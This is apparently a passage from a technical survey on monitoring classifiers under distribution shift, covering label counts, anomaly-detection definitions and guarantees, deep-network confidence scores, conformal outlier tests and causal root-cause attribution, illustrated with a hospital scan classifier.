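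Target labels solve the problem, but the number needed depends on the aim. For 90% coverage, nine labelled cases from a class are enough to guarantee that class's coverage on average, but a single hospital with only nine still has about a 13% chance of coverage below 80% for that class. In Han and Qu's experiments, about 25 labels per class brought coverage close to that of a method with ample target labels. In their theory, halving the acceptable excess in set size requires about four times as many labels.

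The classifier's guesses are a poor substitute for true labels. In the classes where coverage had collapsed, adding the guesses to the true labels improved efficiency by a factor of at most 1.08, even under ideal conditions. At that rate, 25 labels plus the guesses are as informative as 27 labels alone. This limit applies to one family of estimators, but the explanation, that the guesses are least accurate in the classes where they are needed, is likely to apply more widely.

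### How many target labels are enough

Detecting a large rise in error takes a modest number of labels. Suppose the hospital knows that its source error is 7.5%, tolerates up to 12.5% and obtains diagnoses for 80 randomly chosen patients. It judges the change harmful if the classifier was wrong on 16 or more of them. The chance of a false alarm is below 4%, and if the error has risen to 25%, the hospital has an 88% chance of detecting the rise. Measuring the error rate takes more labels. If the rate is near 25%, an estimate within 5 percentage points needs about 290 labels at 95% confidence, and one within 2 points needs about 1,800.

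These figures also allow label-free estimates to be compared with estimates from random labels. When the true error rate is near 50%, the hardest case for sampling, about 2,500 random labels are needed to match the confidence threshold's average error of 0.8 points on ImageNet. On the dataset where the threshold was wrong by 18.3 points, about five labels would have given an equally accurate estimate. A hospital that cannot tell which of these cases it is in should get at least a few dozen diagnoses before trusting a label-free estimate.

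Measuring coverage on a rare class requires many labels. If 5% of patients have tumours, the hospital needs diagnoses for about 500 random patients to find 25 tumours. It could include more of the patients whom the classifier flags as suspicious, but the tumours it found would then be easier to recognise, and the measured coverage would be too high unless the hospital corrected for how it selected patients.

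## What an anomaly is and how to detect one with guarantees

A single case can be out of place even when the distribution as a whole has not changed. The hospital's classifier has only three labels, but it may receive a scan of a patient with tuberculosis, a scan from a faulty machine or a misfiled picture of a knee. An anomaly detector gives each case a nonconformity score and flags those with high scores. Developers cannot train it on every kind of anomaly, because nobody can list them all. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) illustrates this with the conditions for starting a car, which include having no potato in the tail pipe.

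### Four definitions

Researchers define anomalies in several ways, and the same case can be anomalous under one definition but not another. Under the oldest definition in machine learning, a case is anomalous if it has low probability density, which roughly means that few normal cases occur near it. A healthy patient whose heart is on the right side is anomalous in this sense, even though the scanner and the hospital worked as usual.

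*Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2016) instead defines an anomaly as a case generated by a different process from the one that generates normal cases. Such a case may look ordinary, as when a software fault sends a normal-looking old scan under a new patient's name. A case with an unusual score is better called an outlier, whatever produced it.

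In open-set recognition, an anomaly is a member of a class that was absent from the training data, such as the patient with tuberculosis. The last definition is the absence of familiar features. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on deep networks mostly measure this absence. A pneumonia scan half hidden by a metal object lacks familiar features, even though pneumonia is a known class.

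A detector computes a number from the input, so strictly speaking it can find only outliers. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that its success depends on how well that number matches the behaviour of real anomalies in the application.

### Why low density is a poor definition

The density method estimates the density of normal data and flags every case below a threshold, chosen so that, say, 95% of normal cases lie above it. One problem is that density depends on the units and scales in which people record the data. If $z = f(x)$ is a reversible change of scale for a single number, the densities are related by

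$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Density falls where the new scale spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose the brightness $x$ of the hospital's scans lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so dark scans are rare. The table shows how the density changes if the software stores the square or the fourth power of the brightness instead.

| Brightness | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $x^4$ |
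|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

On the original scale, the dark scan is the outlier. After squaring, all scans have the same density, and on the $x^4$ scale the bright scan is the outlier. These changes of scale lose no information, because anyone can recover $x$ from $x^4$.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this is a general problem. Under mild conditions, a continuous, reversible change to just one coordinate can give the points any ranking by density. Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help, because with two or more coordinates another change can swap the densities of any two chosen points and leave that distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a similar case, in which a search for low density misses a signal after the data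 are transformed.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but they point out that cameras and image formats, which were not designed with anomalies in mind, transform the data anyway. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white pixels, but these lie in such a tiny range of colours that their density is as high as that of the black ones, so the density method flags only a particular dark grey.

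The best-known failure came from generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The model needed an average of 3.464 bits per number to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for pictures of house numbers, which it had never been trained on. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the model assigned the house numbers a higher density, by about 3,300 bits per image on average. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to the photographs.

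One explanation is that, in many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain very little of the probability. If 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest when all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from that point because there is far more volume at that distance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. The results varied drastically between types of generative model, even for the same pair of datasets.

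Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models instead. They argue that even an infinite sample of animals and vehicles would not be expected to include a house number, so a perfect model should give it a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even a tiny amount of normally distributed noise to the photographs makes every image possible. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also cautions that the failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model. Zhang and colleagues may well be right about what went wrong with these particular models. But even with a perfect model, density would be a safe guide only to cases that the normal process can never produce, and that process does produce the hospital's rare healthy patients.

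Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in dividing the density of normal data by the density of a "background" distribution that represents anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. (The ratio used to correct for covariate shift instead has the source density in the denominator.) However, the user has to guess how anomalies are distributed. Estimating a density ratio can also fail, as it did with the language-model prompts in Leong's experiment. Raw probabilities are no safer for text, because they depend on arbitrary choices such as how the software divides words into tokens.

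### The isolation forest and rare patterns

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) presents a method that detects anomalies by cutting the data at random, without estimating density. Anomalies are few and different, so random cuts should separate them from the other cases quickly. The numbers below are the default settings in Weka's *IsolationForest*, a widely available implementation.

1. Draw a random subsample of 256 cases.
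2. Choose an attribute at random, then a random cut point between its lowest and highest values in the subsample.
3. Divide the cases at that point. Repeat within each part until every case is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Build 100 such trees and find the average number of cuts, $\bar h(x)$, that it takes to isolate the case $x$.

The usual score is $2^{-\bar h(x)/c}$, where $c$ is the average number of cuts for an ordinary case, about 10.2 for a subsample of 256. An ordinary case scores about 0.5, and a case that takes only four cuts scores about 0.76.

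Suppose 255 scans have a brightness between 0 and 1 and a faulty scan has a brightness of 10. A random cut on brightness has a 90% chance of falling between 1 and 10 and isolating the faulty scan at once. If brightness is only one of ten attributes and the scan is normal on the rest, a random cut has only a 9% chance of isolating it. Its average path is still shorter than normal, but the forest needs many trees to show the difference reliably. Unusual combinations of ordinary values are harder to isolate. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each ordinary, so a single cut on either attribute does not separate a person with both from everybody else.

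The small subsample saves time and can also improve detection. If 20 of the hospital's 10,000 scans come from a faulty machine and look alike, they hide one another in the full dataset, because it takes many cuts to separate one from the other 19. A subsample of 256 contains about 0.5 of them on average, so a faulty scan is usually alone. In *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012) call this effect masking and give it as one reason for subsampling.

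Each group of cases in a tree occupies a box in the space of attributes. When a few random cuts isolate a case, they have found a large box with almost nothing in it. Siddiqui and colleagues turned this idea into a theory. They call any region of the space a pattern $h$ and compare its probability under the data, $P(h)$, with its probability under a reference distribution, $U(h)$, which is usually uniform:

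$$f(h) = \frac{P(h)}{U(h)}$$

If a box takes up half the space but contains 0.1% of the scans, $f(h)$ is 0.002. A case is an outlier at level $\tau$ if it lies in at least one pattern with $f(h) \le \tau$. The detector estimates $f$ from $N$ training cases and flags a new case if any pattern containing it has an estimate of at most $\tau + \varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder) uses a closely related score, the lowest density of any box that contains the case.

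Siddiqui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their detector flags every outlier at level $\tau$ and no case whose patterns all have $f(h)$ above $\tau+\varepsilon$. For a finite set of patterns $H$, it is enough that

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2\, U_{\min}^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

where $U_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $U(h)$. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error for one pattern and then adds up the chances of failure over all of them. With 1,000 patterns that each cover at least 10% of the space, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula requires about 8,500 cases. With a million patterns it requires about 14,000. Shrinking the smallest pattern costs more, since halving $U_{\min}$ multiplies the requirement by four.

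A similar result holds for infinitely many patterns, with the logarithm of their number replaced by a measure of their complexity called the VC dimension. For boxes, the VC dimension is proportional to the number of attributes $d$. Density estimation scales much worse. The error of a standard kernel estimate shrinks like $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, so halving it takes 2.4 times as much data with one attribute and 67 million times as much with 100. This helps explain why isolation forests work in high dimensions, and why Siddiqui and colleagues found that detectors on several benchmarks stopped improving after surprisingly small training sets. However, the theorem guarantees only that the detector will find cases with rare patterns, not that those cases are anomalies.

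### Scores from deep networks

Boxes around individual pixels are not much use for images, so most anomaly detectors for images use the features a trained classifier has learned. Let $z$ be the list of feature activations in the network's last hidden layer. For each class $k$, the classifier computes a logit $\ell_k = w_k \cdot z$, where $w_k$ is the list of weights for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

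There are two simple confidence scores, the highest probability and the highest logit, and low values of either suggest an anomaly. They can disagree, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 3, −5 and −6, with more than 99.9% for the first class in both cases, but the highest logit is much lower in the second. The Mahalanobis score measures distance instead. It finds the average activations $\mu_k$ for each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then takes the distance to the nearest average:

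$$\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Dietterich and Guyer trained classifiers on some classes of image and tested whether each score could pick out images from other classes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random image from a new class gets a more anomalous score than a random image from a known one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

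| Dataset | Highest logit | Highest probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The familiarity hypothesis is that using the highest logit to detect anomalies works mainly because anomalies lack familiar features, not because they have new ones. On CIFAR-10, images from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from new classes about six. With fewer familiar features, all the logits tend to be low.

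To find which features mattered, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in photographs of known classes and recorded which activations fell. They also examined 857 photographs of new classes. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for about 83% of the shortfall. Across all 857, these features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

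The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in the known photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. It further predicts that training on more classes will help, because the network then learns more features. Adding 80 classes to a CIFAR-100 classifier with ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. That result is weaker support, since extra training data could improve a classifier in other ways. The poor Mahalanobis scores are not decisive either, because other researchers have found the method works reasonably well. The breakdown of the logits is the most direct evidence.

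If the hypothesis is right, these detectors will fail in predictable cases. A photograph that contains both a dog and an unknown animal will score as familiar because of the dog. An attacker may be able to hide a new object by altering the image until one logit rises, a threat that *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines. A classifier can also confidently mistake a new class for a known one it resembles, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes as a "familiarity trap". Tuberculosis can look much like pneumonia, so the hospital should not expect it to produce a low logit.

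Li and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that such detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what distinguishes cats from dogs, so it may give a confident answer for an aeroplane that happens to have one of those features. It gives an uncertain answer for a blurry picture that could be either animal, even though the picture is normal. They argue that larger models and training on example outliers do not remove this problem.

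The criticism is correct if the aim is to identify inputs from a different process. It matters less to a hospital that wants to know which of the classifier's answers to distrust, because an ambiguous scan also deserves a second look. The AUROC values also show that the scores help distinguish new classes from known ones. But this has been observed for certain kinds of image, and there is no guarantee that it will hold for others.

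### Guaranteeing that unseen classes are found

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to control the share of unseen-class cases that a detector misses. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning a result is nearly right with high probability.) The method requires a clean sample of only known classes, an unlabelled sample of new cases, and an upper limit on the share $\alpha$ of new cases that belong to unseen classes.

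Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of known-class cases with an anomaly score of at most $t$, and let $F_m(t)$ and $F_a(t)$ be the same for all new cases and for the unseen classes. The new cases are a mixture, so $F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a$. Rearranging gives the share of unseen-class cases that a threshold of $t$ would miss:

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 2% of the hospital's new scans show unseen diseases. At some threshold, 90% of the clean scans and 88.4% of the new ones score too low to be flagged. The detector then misses $(0.884 - 0.98 \times 0.90)/0.02 = 10\%$ of the scans with unseen diseases and finds the other 90%, a calculation that needs no labelled examples of those diseases. It also flags 11.6% of all new scans, and most of those are false alarms.

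If the hospital knows only that the share is at most 4%, the formula gives 50% instead of 10%. The hospital would then choose a lower threshold than it needs, which causes extra false alarms. The guarantee still holds, provided that unseen diseases tend to score higher than known ones. Underestimating the share is more dangerous because it can make the detector look better than it is. In a later journal paper, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tried nine ways of estimating the share when no limit is known.

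Rare classes need a lot of data because the formula divides every error by $\alpha$. With 10,000 new scans, the measured 88.4% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which becomes 16 points in the missed share. Reducing this to 5 points would take more than 100,000 scans, and four times as many if unseen diseases were half as common. The method also assumes that known diseases have the same distribution of scores in both samples. If the mix of scanners changes, $F_0$ from the old scans no longer describes the known diseases in the new ones, and the formula can be badly wrong.

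### Limiting the share of false alarms

A conformal outlier test controls the opposite error, false alarms. It flags a new case if its conformal p-value, computed from normal calibration cases, is at most a chosen threshold, such as 1%. As long as new normal cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the test flags at most 1% of them on average. This holds for any anomaly score, though a bad score makes the test miss more anomalies.

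A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an anomaly, and the detector flags 99% of anomalies and 1% of normal cases. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 anomalies, of which it flags 99. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal cases, so only

$$\frac{99}{99+999} \approx 9\%$$

of the alarms are real. A doctor who checks ten flagged scans will usually find one anomaly or none.

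The doctor cares about the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this below a chosen limit $q$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ new cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. For example, if $m = 1{,}000$, $q = 10\%$ and ten scans have p-values of 0.001, the procedure flags all ten, because $10 \times 0.1/1{,}000 = 0.001$. Among 1,000 normal scans, about one would have a p-value this small by chance, so about one alarm in ten should be false.

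The size of the calibration set limits what the hospital can find. With 999 calibration scans, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure in this example flags either no scans or at least ten. But if one scan in 1,000 is an anomaly, the batch will contain about one anomaly. Flagging a single scan requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration scans. Larger batches do not help much, because the necessary p-value depends mainly on how common anomalies are.

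The original proof for the procedure assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, just as they do with a frozen reference set. Bates and colleagues proved in 2023 that this dependence is positive, which roughly means that the p-values tend to be high or low together. Earlier work had shown that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. Hospitals with unlucky calibration sets get more of the false alarms, but the share of alarms that are false, averaged over all possible calibration sets, stays within the limit.

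That guarantee holds only on average, so it may not hold for a hospital with an unlucky calibration set. Bates and colleagues therefore also constructed more cautious p-values that remain valid for most individual calibration sets. Methods that combine p-values by assuming independence, such as Fisher's, can give invalid results when the p-values share a calibration set.

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the ordinary version with an isolation forest on public space shuttle data. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 20% limit on the share of alarms that are false, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. This was a single run and the anomalies in this dataset are evidently easy to separate, so the detection rate is little evidence of how the method would do on harder problems. If the scanner changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and a healthy patient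 may get a tiny p-value because of the new machine.

### What no detector can learn

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with minor exceptions, no score can beat chance against every possible kind of anomaly, even if the normal distribution is known exactly. This is because a score reduces each case to one number, and a different distribution of cases can produce the same distribution of scores. Suppose a detector's score depends only on a scan's brightness. If a software fault flips every scan from left to right, brightness stays the same, and the detector flags flipped scans exactly as often as normal ones. A detector that checks the position of the heart would find this fault but miss other anomalies.

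In 2022 Fang and colleagues asked a less demanding question, whether an algorithm that trains only on normal cases can, given enough data, approach the best possible performance for every anomaly distribution in some restricted family. They proved that it cannot in several settings, including ones where normal and anomalous cases overlap. For example, a known disease and an unseen one might both produce the same type of scan. If the unseen disease is very rare, the best decision is to treat the scan as normal, and if it is common, the best decision is to flag it. The training data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm cannot learn which decision is better, however much data it has. Fang and colleagues also found that learning is possible in other settings, including some where normal and anomalous cases never overlap and the algorithm can choose from a rich enough set of rules.

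The guarantees above are consistent with these results. Conformal tests limit false alarms but do not guarantee how many anomalies they will find. The method of Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues does guarantee this, but it uses a sample that already contains unseen classes and a limit on how common they are. The guarantee does not cover a disease that first appears after the hospital has collected that sample.

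## Explaining anomalies and changes in distribution

An explanation of an alarm should help a person decide whether the alarm matters and what to do about it. If a scan gets a high anomaly score because it is ten times brighter than normal, a technician should check the machine. If it gets the same score because of an unfamiliar shape in the lung, a doctor should examine the patient. Without an explanation, people may dismiss real anomalies. If a detector flags 90% of anomalies and doctors recognise 70% of those, the hospital finds 63% of all anomalies.

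An explanation can fail in several ways. It is unfaithful if it attributes the result to the lung when the detector responded to the brightness. It can be true but useless, like the statement that an isolation forest separated the scan with only four random cuts. It is unstable if two nearly identical scans, or two runs of the same program on one scan, get different explanations. Even a faithful explanation describes the detector rather than the patient, so if the detector flagged a tuberculosis scan because of an irrelevant mark in the corner, an accurate explanation will direct the doctor's attention to that mark.

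### Revealing one feature at a time

*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) proposes showing an analyst the features of a flagged case one at a time, starting with the most important. The analyst stops once convinced that the case is an anomaly. The number of features this takes, called the minimum feature prefix, measures the quality of the explanation. Smaller is better, and the best possible value is 1.

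The sequential marginal method, the algorithm they recommend, works with any detector that can estimate the density $f$ of normal data for any subset of the features.

1. Start with the feature whose value has the lowest density on its own.
2. Add the feature that gives the lowest joint density together with the features already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is long enough.

If $E_{i-1}$ is the set of the first $i-1$ features, the next one is

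$$e_i = \arg\min_{j \notin E_{i-1}} f(x_{E_{i-1}}, x_j).$$

The features need a common scale, because density depends on the units.

An "independent" version needs less computation. It sorts the features by their separate densities, so it ignores unusual combinations, such as a height of 190 cm with a weight of 50 kg. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried "dropout" methods, which remove a feature and measure how much more normal the case then looks. Redundant features can make these methods fail. If a scan has very high average and peak brightness, removing one feature leaves the other, so the scan still looks almost as abnormal and neither feature seems important.

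Siddiqui and colleagues tested the methods on simulated analysts. For every subset of features, they trained a random forest on the true labels to estimate the probability that a case was normal. The simulated analyst recognised an anomaly when this probability fell to a threshold of 10%, 20% or 30%, and the researchers averaged the results over all three. They used more than 10,000 benchmarks built from seven public datasets with 3 to 11 features each.

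All the methods did better than a random order of features. The marginal methods were significantly better than the dropout methods on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On the space shuttle data, the marginal methods came close to the best possible result, while the dropout methods did little better than a random order. In a separate test on about 620,000 network connections with 41 features, the marginal methods needed to reveal only about one feature on average before the simulated analyst recognised an intrusion.

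The sequential and independent versions performed almost equally well, probably because a single well-chosen feature was usually enough. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential version was often better. Combinations of features may therefore matter more when the detector is good. But the simulated analysts had learned from the true labels and never got tired, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether explanations improve human decisions.

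### Feedback and real analysts

An analyst's verdicts can also improve the detector. In 2018 members of the same research group showed how to do this with an isolation forest. Each branch of each tree has a weight, and a case's anomaly score depends on the weights of the branches it passes through. After each verdict, the program adjusts the weights so that cases similar to a rejected alarm rank lower and cases similar to a confirmed anomaly rank higher. On standard benchmarks, this feedback usually helped find more anomalies for the same number of inspections, though the experiments again used known labels instead of an analyst's verdicts.

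For example, if doctors marked several flagged scans as coming from healthy patients whose hearts are on the right side, the detector would flag fewer such scans. The risk is that it would also give a lower rank to a patient who has both a heart on the right and an unknown disease.

Experiments with real analysts have been less encouraging. In 2021 Jesus and colleagues asked fraud analysts to judge real transactions with different amounts of help. The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding a model's fraud score made them faster and less accurate. Adding explanations of the score recovered some of the lost accuracy. In 2022 Amarasinghe and colleagues made the experiment more realistic and found no evidence that the explanations helped. The model in these studies was a classifier trained on known fraud, not an anomaly detector, but the task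 of judging an alarm is similar. The results are a good reason not to assume that a plausible explanation will help.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain an anomaly score, let $v(T)$ be the average score when the features in the set $T$ have the flagged case's values and the others have values from normal data. Add the features one at a time and note how much each one changes the score. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is its average contribution over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ features:

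$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{earlier features and } j) - v(\text{earlier features})\big]$$

Suppose that neither a height of 190 cm nor a weight of 50 kg raises the anomaly score by itself, but the two together raise it by 10 points. Whichever feature is added second contributes all 10 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 5. Shapley values always add up to the total change in the score. However, both features would also have a value of 5 if each raised the score by 5 points on its own, which is a different kind of anomaly.

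A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have prevented the alarm, such as a weight of 70 kg instead of 50. A height of 165 cm might also have prevented it. A program that starts its search from a random point may report different changes on different runs, so it is better to show the analyst several.

These explanations concern the detector's calculation, not the process that produced the data. Changing the recorded weight to 70 kg would stop the alarm, but if the scales are faulty, they will still weigh the next patient incorrectly.

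### Tracing an outlier to its cause

Finding the cause of an outlier is not a matter of picking the most unusual measurement, because an effect can be more unusual than its cause. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, give an example that translates easily to the hospital. Let $X$ be the temperature of a scanner's sensor and $Y$ the noise in its images, both measured from their usual levels, with

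$$Y = X + N.$$

Here the temperature $X$ and the disturbance $N$ are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. One day $X = 2$ and $N = 1$, so the image noise is $Y = 3$. The temperature is 2 standard deviations above average. The image noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so a value of 3 is $3/\sqrt 2 \approx 2.1$ standard deviations above average and looks slightly more unusual. But a technician should investigate the temperature first, since a disturbance of at least 1 occurs on 16% of days.

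Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed this idea into a method for dividing responsibility among causes. The method requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It also requires equations that give each variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, and that let the user work out the noise terms from the data. In the example, $N$ is $Y - X$, and $X$ is its own noise term because nothing in the graph causes it.

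The method can use any anomaly score, but it first converts the score to a common scale:

$$S(y) = -\ln \Pr(\text{a score at least as extreme as that of } y)$$

An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, whatever the units. For simplicity, only high values of $Y$ count as extreme here. The user keeps some noise terms at today's values, draws the others from their normal distributions and calculates how often $Y$ would be 3 or more.

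| Noise terms kept at today's values | Probability that $Y \ge 3$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.695% |
| $N$ only | 2.275% |
| $X$ only | 15.87% |
| Both | 100% |

Each term's contribution is the logarithm of the factor by which it raises this probability. The temperature contributes $\ln(15.87/1.695) = 2.24$ if the user fixes it first and $\ln(100/2.275) = 3.78$ if second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 3.01, and that of the disturbance is 1.07. The two Shapley values add up to $S(3) = 4.08$, so the temperature gets 74% of the responsibility, even though its value is less unusual than the image noise.

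Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated systems with at least ten possible causes each. They added between one and five large disturbances to each system and checked how well the method ranked them. With the correct causal graph, it did better on average than ranking variables by how many standard deviations they were from normal. Its rankings got worse when they deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the graph's arrows before fitting the equations, but were still no worse than the simple rankings. However, the simulated systems and the fitted equations were all linear, and the researchers warn that the method may not give sensible results if the equations have completely the wrong form.

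They also applied it to four days in March 2019 with extreme flows on an English river, just below the point where three rivers meet. The method attributed the extremes mainly to high flows upstream. This is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for the method, because the researchers had assumed that the downstream flow was the sum of the upstream flows plus a remainder, and they had no independent record of the correct shares.

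The need for equations is a serious limitation, because different equations can fit the same data. Suppose an indicator light is red or green with equal probability, whichever of two rooms a scanner is in. The room may have no effect on the light, or a hidden coin flip may decide whether the colour matches the room. The data would look the same in both cases, but moving the scanner would have changed today's colour only in the second. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) identifies two further problems. The method has to make predictions for extreme conditions, where there are few data, and the number of combinations doubles with each new variable, passing a million at 20 variables.

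The calculation becomes much simpler if there is only one root cause. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, show that, when the causal graph is unknown, choosing the variable with the highest anomaly score is a reasonable heuristic. Their proof covers graphs in which at most one path connects any two variables. This may seem to contradict the temperature example. But a weak outlier is unlikely to cause a much stronger one, as Janzing and colleagues had already proved for two variables:

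$$\Pr\big(S(Y) \ge c + \delta \mid S(X) \ge c\big) \le e^{-\delta}$$

The temperature has a score of 3.78 and the image noise has a score of 4.08. They differ by 0.3, which gives a bound of about 74%, so the larger score is almost no evidence about which variable is the cause. A difference of 3 gives a bound of 5%, so the heuristic is much safer when one score is far above the rest.

Other researchers have removed different restrictions. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) allows the fault to lie in the connection between two variables, for example if the same temperature suddenly produces twice as much image noise. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, study linear systems with feedback loops without needing to know the graph. If the disturbance is strong enough and spreads in the normal way, their method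 produces a short list containing the true causes and some variables in the same loops. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) uses gradients to speed up the calculation and proves a connection with Shapley values.

### Dividing up a rise in the error rate

The same problem of order arises when a whole distribution changes. Suppose scanner B's share of the hospital's scans rises from 10% to 80%, and the classifier's error rate on B's scans rises from 30% to 40%, while its error rate on scanner A's scans stays at 5%. Both changes affect the total error rate.

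| | Error on B is 30% | Error on B is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scans from B | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 80% of scans from B | 25% | 33% |

The total rises by 25.5 percentage points. If the hospital changes the mix of scanners first in its calculation, the mix accounts for 17.5 points and the new error rate for 8. In the opposite order, the new error rate accounts for 1 point and the mix for 24.5. The results differ because the two changes together add 7 points more than the sum of what each adds alone. Shapley values split these 7 points equally, which gives 21 points for the mix and 4.5 for the new error rate.

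Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, generalise this calculation. They use a causal graph to write the distribution of all the variables as a product of mechanisms, each giving the distribution of one variable in terms of its direct causes:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(x_j \mid \text{direct causes of } x_j)$$

One method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones in every order and averages the effects on the quantity of interest, such as a company's mean stock level. A mechanism's contribution can be negative if its change partly cancels another's. The method assumes that the causal graph stays the same, and it does not cover arbitrary changes by an adversary. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still uses this method as a starting point.

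A mechanism may account for most of the change in a distribution but a smaller share of the harm. Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change in the joint distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits exactly into one part for each mechanism. For the joint distribution of scanners and errors in the example, the mix of scanners contributes 1.363 and the new error rate 0.018. The new error rate therefore accounts for only 1.3% of the change in distribution but, by its Shapley value, 18% of the rise in the overall error rate.

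For this reason, *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies Shapley values directly to a model's performance. To estimate the error rate when only some mechanisms have changed, it weights each old case by the density ratios for those mechanisms. The method requires observations of every variable in the graph. Like other methods that use density ratios, it cannot handle scans from an unknown scanner C.

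The attribution depends on the causal graph even when the change in performance is the same. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model predicts $Y$ as $\phi X$. $Y$ causes $X$ in the first process, and $X$ causes $Y$ in the second. In both, the effect equals the cause plus noise, and the mean of the cause rises. If $\phi = 0.5$ and the mean rises from 0 to 2, the expected squared error increases by 1 in both processes. The method should attribute this increase to the mechanism for $Y$ in the first process and to the mechanism for $X$ in the second. Observational data do not generally reveal the direction of causation, so someone has to supply it.

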